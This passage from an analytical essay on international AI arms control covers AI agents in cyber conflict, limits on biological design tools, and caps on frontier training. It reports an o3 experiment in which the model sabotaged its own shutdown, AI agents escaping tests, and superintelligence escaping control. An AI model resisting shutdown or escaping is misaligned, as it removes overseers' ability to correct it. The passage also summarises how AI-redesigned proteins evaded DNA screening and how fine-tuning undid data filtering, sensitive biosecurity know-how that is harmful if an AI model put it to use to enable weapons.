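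Attacks on hospitals are the easiest to limit because disabling a hospital brings an army little advantage. As the low-value criterion predicts, most governments could give up such attacks. The main danger is an agent that reaches a hospital by mistake. The ICRC has been developing a digital emblem, a marker that software could recognise much as soldiers recognise a red cross on a roof. Developers could train agents to stop when they find one. The marker would also help criminals find hospitals, though most are easy to find already. Power grids would be much harder to protect this way because an army can gain a lot by cutting off an enemy's electricity.

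States would have reasons both to break and to keep a ban on cyber attacks against nuclear command systems. A state might gain an enormous advantage by cheating, because it could block its enemy's launch orders. But an intruder in those systems could cause a false alarm or convince the other side that a first strike was coming, and the intruder's own country would be the likely target of a mistaken launch. A useful rule would have to forbid breaking in at all, even to spy, since a victim who finds an intruder cannot know the intruder's purpose. Some American satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and an enemy would want to disrupt those in a conventional war, so the rule would be more likely to survive if it excluded such shared systems.

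Neither rule would stop a government willing to accept the consequences, and identifying the attacker would often be slow. The rules could still hold in most years between rivals that each have hospitals and nuclear forces to protect, because either could easily retaliate in kind.

Notifying each other of accidents would require even less of states. Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. In 2013, the United States and Russia began using their nuclear hotline centres for messages about cyber incidents too. Borghard and Lonergan, in *Confidence Building Measures*, describe such arrangements as a way to guard against unintended conflicts, but warn that they have limits. The US–China incident channel agreed in September could carry similar messages about AI agents.

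The sender of a notice should state when the agent got in, which systems it reached and how to remove it, and should offer the agent's records, because a bare claim of an accident would reassure nobody. These details would also make the channel difficult to abuse. A spy agency that passed off a real operation as a failed test would have to show the victim how to shut it out, and would lose its access. The sender would have to reveal the flaw that its agent had used, but that exposes much less than opening a whole network to inspectors.

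Giving notice quickly is the harder problem, because private companies run most of these tests and may not discover for weeks that an agent has escaped, or may prefer to keep quiet. Any agreement to give notice of accidents would therefore need national laws that make developers report break-ins to their governments quickly.

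## Limits on AI tools for biological design

An AI model can break into a network and do damage by itself, but when it designs a protein it produces only a string of letters, and somebody still has to make the molecule in a laboratory. Governments and companies can therefore intervene at several points, by restricting the data a model learns from, the people who may use it and the DNA that suppliers will make.

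### What the tools do

A protein is a chain of smaller units whose order largely determines the protein's shape and what it does in a cell. A *biological design tool* is an AI model that has learned such patterns from large collections of biological data. Some tools predict how a protein will fold or how a change would affect it. Others propose new proteins for a purpose the user specifies, such as attaching to a tumour.

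Genome models work on DNA in a similar way. One of them, Evo 2, learned from 9 trillion base pairs of DNA (Brixi et al., 2026, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). Researchers have also used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and the resulting viruses worked (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index*).

Chatbots mostly explain what experts already know, so the main worry is that they could help novices catch up. Biological design tools are harder for novices to use, but GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that some could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible. This distinction is fading because general AI agents can now choose and operate some of these tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that this may reduce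 the expertise a user needs.

Researchers and governments have proposed four main limits:

- developers leave sensitive data, such as the genomes of dangerous viruses, out of training;
- developers control access, so that only approved scientists can use the riskiest tools;
- companies build safeguards into general models, which then refuse dangerous requests;
- firms that make DNA to order check what each customer wants and who the customer is.

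In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tightened the safeguards on their general-purpose models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Specialised biological tools have far fewer protections. The research group Epoch AI found safeguards of any kind in only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI models.

### Terrorists and governments

These limits could serve two aims, which differ greatly in how much a state would gain by cheating. One is to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists. The Diplomat's *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue Should Start With an Eye on Chem-Bio* (2024) suggested that Washington and Beijing begin their AI talks with this subject, since neither wants terrorists to have such tools. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a government that gains nothing by breaking an agreement will comply without inspections.

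Neglect is a bigger danger than cheating. Checks cost money and irritate customers, while much of the benefit goes to people in other countries. A government that doesn't require them spares its companies this burden and still gets some protection from other countries' checks. Even the United States has been inconsistent. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration is reviving biosecurity work years after slashing the government departments responsible for it.

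Many countries would also have to take part, because a terrorist needs only one careless supplier. Zakaria's team at RAND Europe, a research institute, counted 1,131 biological AI tools from 76 countries. But one country's carelessness gives it no military advantage, so its rivals have no reason to abandon their own checks in response.

The four limits do little to serve the other aim, which is to stop governments from using the tools in secret weapons work. A government can train its own model on its own data, and its laboratories can make their own DNA. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids governments to develop germ weapons, whether or not they use AI to design them, but it has no inspectors.

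CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* considers an additional political promise by China, Russia and the United States not to use AI in research to develop advanced biological weapons. It says the three presidents are unlikely to agree to this now. The promise would also add little in law, because the Biological Weapons Convention already bans developing such weapons by any method. But it might give diplomats a reason to discuss what each country's military is doing with these tools.

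### Screening DNA orders

Many scientists buy DNA from specialised companies. As *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains, a company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It also checks whether the customer, the institution and the stated purpose are plausible. The comparison can detect a dangerous sequence only if it at least somewhat resembles an entry in the databases.

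A team led by Microsoft tested that assumption. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used openly available AI software to redesign harmful proteins on a computer so that they looked different but might still work. Existing screening software missed thousands of the redesigned versions. The team then helped the developers repair the software. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that the repaired software detected an average of 97 per cent of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

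Nobody made the dangerous proteins, so "likely to work" is a computer's prediction. A later laboratory study of harmless proteins suggested that current tools may not be good enough to disguise a protein that thoroughly and keep it working. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) then reported a harder test of the repaired software. Two of the four products did well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades.

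The 2026 study also warns that this method will stop working if AI learns to design functioning proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Screeners would then have to predict what a sequence does, and no software for that is ready to use. The researchers withheld their detailed data because it could help an attacker, but other scientists can apply for it through an international biosecurity organisation, a small example of controlled access.

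Screening is therefore a good barrier against a terrorist who orders from a careful company. It does nothing about suppliers that do not screen, which Harvard's Belfer Center lists as a weakness of the current system.

### Leaving data out of training

Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the omission made the model worse at predictions about human viruses, as the developers intended. But they released the model openly, so anyone could try to train it further.

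Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested the safeguard in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. After less than an hour of further training on one advanced chip, the model handled some of the missing viruses about as well as harmless DNA. This worked only for species closely related to those in the added data. For more distant relatives, much longer training brought a modest improvement in one case and none in another.

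Wei and colleagues also compared the model's predictions about mutations in human viruses with laboratory measurements. Further training raised the average correlation from 0.03 to 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match. This was close to the score of a model whose training data had included viruses from the start, which suggests that further training removed most of the safeguard, although the model's predictions were still weak.

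Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training their own models with and without viral proteins. Leaving out the viral proteins hurt performance on viruses and hardly affected anything else. Encouragingly, the effect grew with model size, but even for the largest model, restoring the lost performance cost only about $80 in computing time.

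Leaving data out of a biological model's training may stop a casual user, because adding the missing capability takes suitable data and some skill in machine learning. A government could easily supply both. Withholding data would work better for unpublished measurements, since an attacker could not download them. But the same secrecy could also hide a state's own capabilities, because outsiders cannot judge what a model has learned from data they have never seen.

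### How many tools are dangerous

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed what a malicious user could do with 57 of the most advanced tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* and Zakaria give the results.

| Rating | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action needed | 29 | 51% |

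More than 60 per cent of the tools in the red group were open source, so their developers cannot recall them. Shaw and colleagues point out that AI companies' release decisions can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. Many of the open biological tools come from universities, which may have no staff to assess misuse.

The ratings describe how a tool could be misused, and a tool rated red is not itself a weapon. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes Steph Guerra, who led RAND's work on a plan for safeguards, as saying in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Guerra worried more about open tools and data than about those of drug companies, which already restrict access for commercial reasons.

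### Would better design make germ weapons worth having?

The objections that American officials raised in 1969 still matter. *Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 article by Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, likewise describes biological weapons as potentially devastating and cheap, but slow and unpredictable. CEPA argues that AI makes sophisticated weapons easier to design but does not remove these drawbacks or the other reasons not to use such weapons.

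That argument is less secure if some of the difficulties come from the organism itself, because designers might one day have better control over how quickly an agent acts and how far it spreads. Biological weapons can also be used against targets other than people. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) covers threats to agriculture and equipment. A government might expect weaker retaliation for ruining a harvest than for causing an epidemic.

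Deniability could matter even more. Outbreaks happen naturally, and governments still disagree about how the Covid pandemic began. A state that wanted to weaken a rival without starting a war might value that doubt. A novel agent could also lack the features that investigators use to trace a known strain to a particular laboratory.

But a state that hides its responsibility cannot use the attack to demand anything, because the victim does not know whom to appease. The victim may also retaliate on suspicion, perhaps against the wrong country. Control is also uncertain. A computer's design is only a prediction, and Wei and colleagues' results show how poor such predictions can be, so a cautious general would want trials. But animal tests reveal little about how a disease would spread among people, and large trials risk discovery or an accident like the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

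Design tools therefore shorten one stage of making a weapon and leave production, testing and delivery largely unchanged. A state starting from nothing would gain little time, but one with a secret programme would gain more because it would already have the other stages in place.

The evidence so far suggests that AI has done little to raise the military value of germ weapons. But the treaty depends on what governments believe about that value. Soviet leaders built a huge programme around weapons that Washington thought nearly useless. Paxton fears that the contest over AI could distort such beliefs again. If the United States tries to deny China a powerful technology with both civilian and military uses, Chinese leaders may also become more suspicious of American biological research and respond with secret work of their own.

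Governments can also make biological weapons less useful without any agreement. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) propose better disease monitoring, faster medical responses and stronger methods of tracing an attack to its source. An attack would then do less harm, and the attacker would be more likely to be identified. The same AI tools can help to design vaccines and treatments. However, a rival may mistake this defensive work for preparations to attack, especially if it is secret.

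### Accusations against Russia and North Korea

The US government believes that at least two members of the convention have biological weapons programmes. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) repeats the accusation that Russia still has an offensive programme. It describes North Korea's programme as "dedicated" and "national-level", as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). American officials think North Korea has had some biological weapons capability since at least the 1960s.

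The department also raised concerns about Iran and China. According to The Washington Times (2025), the department found that in 2024 China's military continued biological research with possible military uses, and used AI in some of it. This is a weaker accusation, since research on toxins and pathogens can also serve defence.

If the United States is right about Russia and North Korea, the low-value criterion has a problem. Both countries have nuclear weapons, which American officials in 1969 considered a good reason to do without germ weapons. Either their governments see a use for germ weapons that Washington does not, or they have other motives. Paxton suggests that prestige, the survival of a regime or the independence of a bureaucracy can all lead a state to pursue such weapons. An old programme may also continue because its scientists and officers want to keep their jobs.

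Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the accusations are true, because the public reports give conclusions but little of the intelligence behind them. In 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile germ-weapons laboratories, which turned out not to exist. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine and asked the council to investigate, but only Russia and China voted in favour.

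### Why a secret programme is hard to find

A biologist working on a weapon can use the same software, data and much of the same equipment as one working on a drug, whereas a missile designer eventually needs a missile. Pacific Forum notes that ordinary pharmaceutical and medical research can mask weapons work, as vaccine production did in the Soviet programme.

The computing also leaves few signs of cheating. Many design tools need so little of it that a state can train or run them without a large data centre. GovAI warns that rules requiring developers to report only very large training runs may miss these tools. If a state runs an open tool on its own computers, the tool's developer will have no record of the state's requests.

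Even a complete record might not show what a user intended. In September 2026 Anthropic published cases in which people had used its models for work that could support a biological weapon. It tried to judge their intentions from the pathogens involved, the users' institutions and any attempt to hide who they were. Paxton describes one case in which Claude helped because the request was about *attenuation*, making a pathogen weaker, which is a normal step in developing some vaccines. Anthropic had trouble interpreting the conversation even though it could read it, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less information.

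This is why Vaynman and Volpe placed modern biotechnology in their dead zone. Inspectors could learn more by visiting laboratories, interviewing staff and comparing records with the equipment on site. But the United States rejected such visits in 2001 to protect biodefence work and company secrets. Companies now have even more to protect, because some AI models are trained on valuable private data.

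### Trump's AI verification system

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, Donald Trump announced an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. He promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain what data it would use, who would run it or what would happen when it found something suspicious.

More than fourteen months later, the convention still had no way to verify compliance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said so on 7 December 2026 to a working group of its members on strengthening the treaty, and added that it has no permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

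Software could compare scientific papers, company records, trade data and satellite images, and look for inconsistencies, such as a large vaccine plant that sells no vaccine. Like better satellites in the Cold War, it would raise the chance of detecting cheating without sending foreign inspectors into secret sites.

False alarms would be a serious problem, however. Suppose, for illustration, that the world had 10,000 relevant laboratories and factories, and ten were secretly working on weapons. A system that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the others would flag about 200 innocent sites, so only about one flagged site in 23 would be working on weapons. Identifying those sites would require the on-site inspections that governments could not agree on.

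Getting governments to trust a monitoring model would be harder than building one. Russia and China would have little reason to accept an American model's findings, and the United States would not accept theirs. An international team could run a shared system and publish the evidence behind each alert for governments to check. But the system could analyse only what states published or others could observe, and it took defectors to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme.

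### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists called in the journal *Science* for a halt to work aimed at creating *mirror bacteria*. Many molecules of life can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things use only one form of each. All known proteins, for example, consist mainly of left-handed units. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms.

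No such organism exists, and the scientists thought it was probably at least a decade away. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and that it would have few natural enemies. If it escaped, it might spread widely and be impossible to remove. Some signatories had earlier hoped to create mirror cells themselves. The scientists concluded that nobody should try unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe, and they asked funders not to pay for such work.

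Mirror bacteria are a useful test of restraint because no army has them and no company depends on them. Under the low-value criterion, a limit should be easy, because a government that released them could not protect its own population or crops and would therefore lose by cheating. The scientists also asked for the limit themselves, whereas leading Soviet biologists had promoted germ weapons.

Slow progress also makes cheating easier to detect. If a secret project took ten years, and other countries had only a 10 per cent chance of discovering it each year, they would still have about a 65 per cent chance of finding it before it succeeded. If a state can copy a design tool in minutes, other countries don't have those years to detect the violation.

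The restraint is still voluntary and comes from scientists, not governments. No treaty specifically bans making mirror bacteria for peaceful research, although the Biological Weapons Convention would forbid making them as weapons. A state that suspected a rival of secret work might start its own project to study defences.

The boundary is also clearer at the end of the research than at the intermediate steps. Mirror-image molecules cannot reproduce, and some could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The 2024 call did not oppose work on these molecules, and Ting Zhu, a Chinese biologist whose laboratory makes them, has warned against stopping it. Governments would therefore have to decide which intermediate steps to forbid, which would be easier now than after companies had invested in them.

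## Caps on frontier training: what a state would gain by breaking one

Armies and companies lose almost nothing by giving up mirror bacteria, but they would lose a great deal by giving up frontier training, the training of the most capable AI models. Companies depend on it for their income, and governments expect the resulting models to affect almost every kind of military power.

How much a state would gain by breaking a training cap depends on what it could do with *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every task. Some analysts think superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest. Others think it would escape its builder's control or that rivals would soon have it too.

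### What a cap could restrict

A *compute ceiling* is a limit on training compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed one, borrowing principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. A newer draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and members would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2022, roughly twenty times the ceiling. The agreement would still allow people to use current AI applications that are safe.

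Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation, which weakens any fixed ceiling. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell threefold every year, then after three years a run at MIRI's ceiling would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today, more than GPT-4's training used. The draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban would make the agreement much harder to police, because a few people in an office can develop a forbidden idea. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

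The physicist Anthony Aguirre would set the training cap a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ operations, and would also limit how fast a finished model may run. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025, ch. 8) presents these limits as a way to prevent anyone from building AI that matches people in every area.

A *capability ceiling* restricts what a model can do, however its developer trained it. For example, states could forbid models that can break into a well-defended network. This is closer to what governments fear, but developers can test a model only once they have at least partly built it, and by then a cheating state already has the capability it wanted.

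A ban on superintelligence specifies an outcome to avoid, but governments would still need a number or a test to decide where to stop. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre runs, organised a public call for a ban that would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public supported it. OpenAI's leaders at the time, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

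States could also agree to announce large training runs without limiting them. The European Union already requires developers to notify it when a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations in training. The Biden administration required reports above 10²⁶ until Donald Trump revoked its order in January 2025. A duty to announce doesn't restrict training, but it gives rivals notice of a run they might otherwise learn about too late.

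### The perplexity proposal

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people themselves became more capable.

They suggest limiting *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of text) a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, its *loss* is the average of −ln p over the whole text, and its perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have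 lower perplexity, so the limit would set a minimum.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested this measure the week before and published the company's scores. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal is also an agreement between companies, although Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki called in September for mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

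Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but found it flawed as a limit. Loss measures only *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out *reinforcement learning*, in which the model later learns by trial and reward to write code and solve problems. Kaplan also argued that developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

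OpenAI's own perplexity scores support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all the progress came after pretraining. A floor just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress. Pretraining has since improved sharply again, so a floor would slow developers more now than in 2024. Scores are also hard to compare between companies because they divide text into fragments differently and test on different data.

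Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that ability rose about 52 per cent as fast among openly released models with the same perplexity as among the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that held for closed models too, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. In practice it might slow progress less, because developers who could not improve pretraining would put all their effort into the later stages. Navies did much the same in the 1920s, building cruisers after the Washington treaty capped battleships.

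Such a gap makes the limit less useful but easier to keep, since a state can go on improving its models without cheating.

### If the first state to build it could dominate the rest

If each superintelligence could design a better one, a state that gained a few months' lead by breaking the cap might widen that lead while its rivals obeyed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND, the analyst Karl Mueller lists the powers that enthusiasts expect such a state to have. They include weapons and cyber attacks that no other country could stop, a shield against even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating rival political systems.

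A small lead can give a state a large advantage. Judging by results on the British government's hardest test network, a state with GPT-6 Astra would have far outmatched a rival with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model only months older.

If superintelligence brought even some of these powers, states would be more tempted to break this cap than any other limit. In the earlier bargaining example, the disputed stakes were worth 10 over the whole future, so a weapon that took a state from having none of them to having all of them would have G = 10. With the other figures unchanged and a one-in-ten chance of success per period, a deal would need a 38 per cent chance of detecting each attempt. With a three-in-ten chance of success, no amount of monitoring would be enough. A cap could therefore survive even if breaking it promised a decisive weapon, but only if a breakout was likely to be slow.

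### If nobody could control it

MIRI's researchers expect a superintelligence to destroy its builder along with everyone else. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that nothing stops AI at the human level, that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and that present methods would very probably give it the wrong ones. If they are right, a state that secretly built such a system would harm itself. Aguirre argues in a later essay that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". OpenAI has come closer to this position, warning that something vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if its aims match ours.

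A simple calculation shows where this disagrees with the expectation of a decisive lead. Suppose that a superintelligence under a state's control would bring that state a gain of 10, and that losing control would cost it 90. If p is the chance of losing control, the state can expect

10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p

| Chance of losing control | Expected result of cheating |
|---|---|
| 3% | +7 |
| 10% | 0 |
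| 20% | −10 |
| 50% | −40 |

A state can expect to gain from cheating only if the chance of losing control is below 10 per cent. These figures are invented, and the threshold depends on them. If the harm from losing control were 990 instead of 90, the threshold would be 1 per cent.

Experts disagree about the real probability. Bensinger and colleagues quote two statements by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. He suggested telling governments that there was a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, but said in 2024 that the risk was actually more than 50 per cent. These figures show how far apart two governments' estimates could be, even after listening to the same expert, although neither figure is an estimate for a single secret project.

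Governments may estimate the risk differently, and the one with the lowest estimate has the most reason to break the cap. If Washington put the risk at 20 per cent and Beijing at 3 per cent, Washington would obey the cap out of self-interest, while Beijing would expect to gain 7 by breaking it. The danger grows with the number of countries able to build the system. If five governments could build it, and each had an independent 15 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it was safe enough, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 56 per cent.

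Fear of losing control also deters cheating only if each side expects the other to hold back. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 per cent and China is certain that the United States will build the system anyway. If China stays out, it has an 80 per cent chance of losing 10 because its rival wins and a 20 per cent chance of losing 90, an expected loss of 26. If it joins the race with an even chance of winning, the possible gain and loss of 10 cancel out, and its expected loss is 90 times the chance of disaster. Racing is then the better choice unless it raises that chance above about 29 per cent. A state in this position prefers to comply only if it has some assurance that its rival will too, whereas in the usual arms control problem it prefers to cheat whatever its rival does.

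A realistic cap would also leave a safety margin below the point where control might fail. A state could train a model slightly over the cap and get one that is better at hacking, with little risk of losing control of it. Fear of catastrophe would keep the state from building superintelligence, but not from going slightly over the cap.

### If leads are short and nuclear weapons still work

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that superintelligence would be decisive even for a state that controlled it. Fearon argues in the RAND collection that, to be decisive, it would have to give the state either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence against nuclear attack, and expects neither.

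A disarming strike would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its moves by tossing a coin, which no computer could predict from the information it had. A frightened state could also get around a perfect missile shield by smuggling bombs into its enemy's cities in advance. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous for the United States to invade. A country enriched by AI would face much the same danger if it invaded China or Russia.

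Fearon concedes that better targeting and hacking could help a state seize territory that its opponent would not risk a nuclear war over, and mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan. That is a large exception, because Taiwan is the most likely cause of a war between China and the United States. Fearon also offers no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, so Fearon's argument does not answer MIRI's.

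In the same collection, Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time, leaving little chance for anyone to exploit a lead. One reason to agree is that a state that fell behind could steal the leader's model. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes that the leading companies are far from able to keep out skilled state hackers. A thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model.

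But leads have been short partly because everyone was racing. Under a cap, complying states would stop advancing, so a secret lead could last until someone discovered it. Short leads also weaken the case for a cap. If superintelligence changes little between nuclear powers, a state gains less from both cheating and a deal.

Governments will act on what they expect from AI, whether or not Fearon is right. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate superintelligence's military potential to a nervous rival, but notes that the US government has little influence compared with companies that need to attract investors.

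### What the honest parties give up

Unlike a cap on nuclear warheads, a training cap would hurt the civilian economy by delaying better medicines, software and scientific tools, even if everyone could keep the models they have now. Subtracting these losses from the surplus in the bargaining model gives a rough idea of their effect. Suppose a deal saves 2 but forgoes civilian progress worth 1.5. With G = 5 and a one-in-ten chance of success per period, the required chance of detection rises from about 10 per cent to about 75 per cent. If the cap prevented a catastrophe, that benefit would add to the surplus and could outweigh everything else.

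The civilian value of a more capable model is more likely to make a state renounce a training cap openly than break it in secret. A government can use a hidden model for spying or weapons design, but it cannot sell the model to millions of customers without revealing that it exists. A state that mainly wanted economic growth would have to renounce the cap, as Finland renounced the landmine treaty.

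Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before very advanced AI arrives, when governments can only guess how far their rivals have got. A cap could prolong that period. She recommends developing AI quickly and letting rivals observe progress through signs such as published test results and the scale of training. States could also share that information under a cap, so her argument is a stronger objection to secrecy than to limits.

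A common cap on AI also affects the leader and the follower differently, because the follower may keep improving until it reaches the cap, while the leader has to wait. A missile freeze in 1964, by contrast, would have kept the Soviet Union behind, so it had little reason to accept one. An AI cap would require the United States to give up its lead and China to give up the chance to take one. China would also have to trust that the United States, which has more advanced chips, was not using them in secret.

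### Would Beijing sign and cheat?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026), Dodge and Hochberg give two reasons why China would welcome a treaty. First, they say, China intends to cheat. American courts would make American companies obey, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. Second, China is behind in both models and the hardware to run them, so it benefits when everyone else slows down.

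They cite as evidence China's record on trade agreements and German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. They also describe how restricted technology reaches China. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of more than 50 public tenders found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking cloud access to such chips or to restricted AI services. China's broken 2015 promise on commercial hacking, which they do not mention, is better evidence than any of these because China made that promise itself.

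China never agreed to the American export rules, so its evasion of them shows how difficult enforcement is, not how China treats its own commitments. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, but destroyed its banned missiles under the INF Treaty, which did. This suggests verification matters at least as much as the character of the government. Dodge and Hochberg reply that verification is impossible for AI because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. This is a good objection to limits on how people use a model, but a compute ceiling applies to training, whatever the model is for.

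Their claim that China would gain by slowing the leader also has a weakness. They say that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. If Chinese developers advance partly by copying, a cap that stopped American progress would leave them less to copy. Mueller suggests that Beijing may be content to let the Americans develop the technology first and then put it to better use.

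Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips and manufacturing tools and to move as fast as possible. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is incredibly important, but they do not explain why moving faster would keep American systems under control.

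Neither the US nor China has offered to accept a cap. The US plan of July 2025 is called *Winning the Race*, and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not safety. China published its own plan three days after the American one, proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization and calling for international rules, but not for a cap on training. Trump and Xi have since agreed to a dialogue on AI. In September Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI would have to obey a cap, asked the UN Security Council for shared standards on frontier AI.

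### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain one another without a treaty. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, described what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. They argued that if one state tried to build a superintelligence alone, its rivals would sabotage the project before finding out whether that state would dominate them or lose control of it.

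Rivals would begin by spying and could then spoil a training run with covert cyber attacks. If those failed, they could attack power stations or data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the great powers were already roughly in this position and should make it more stable. They recommended that governments make clear how they would escalate, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

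In the bargaining model, sabotage lowers λ, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If sabotage stopped two of every three attempts that would otherwise have worked, λ would fall from 0.3 to 0.1. With G = 5, the required chance of detection would drop from 56 per cent to about 10 per cent.

Mueller doubts that states could make themselves vulnerable in this way. Cities are exposed to nuclear attack because missile defence is difficult and a few warheads do great damage. American AI development, by contrast, is spread over many sites and several private companies, which have their own reasons to protect it. Small covert attacks might cause only a short delay, since engineers can restart a run from a saved copy, while an attack big enough to stop the work could start a war.

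Threats of retaliation might not deter the saboteur either. Mueller writes that a state losing the race might gladly trade "its rook for an opponent's queen". That makes the threat of sabotage credible, but it also gives a nervous follower a reason to attack a leader that has broken no agreement. Fearon would add that such an attack makes little sense if nuclear weapons already protect the follower from conquest.

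A treaty could reduce this danger by specifying in advance which training runs justify a response. Without that agreement, each government would have to guess which American or Chinese run to stop. With or without a treaty, a government would have to find a run before it could sabotage it.

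## Caps on frontier training: whether a secret run would be found

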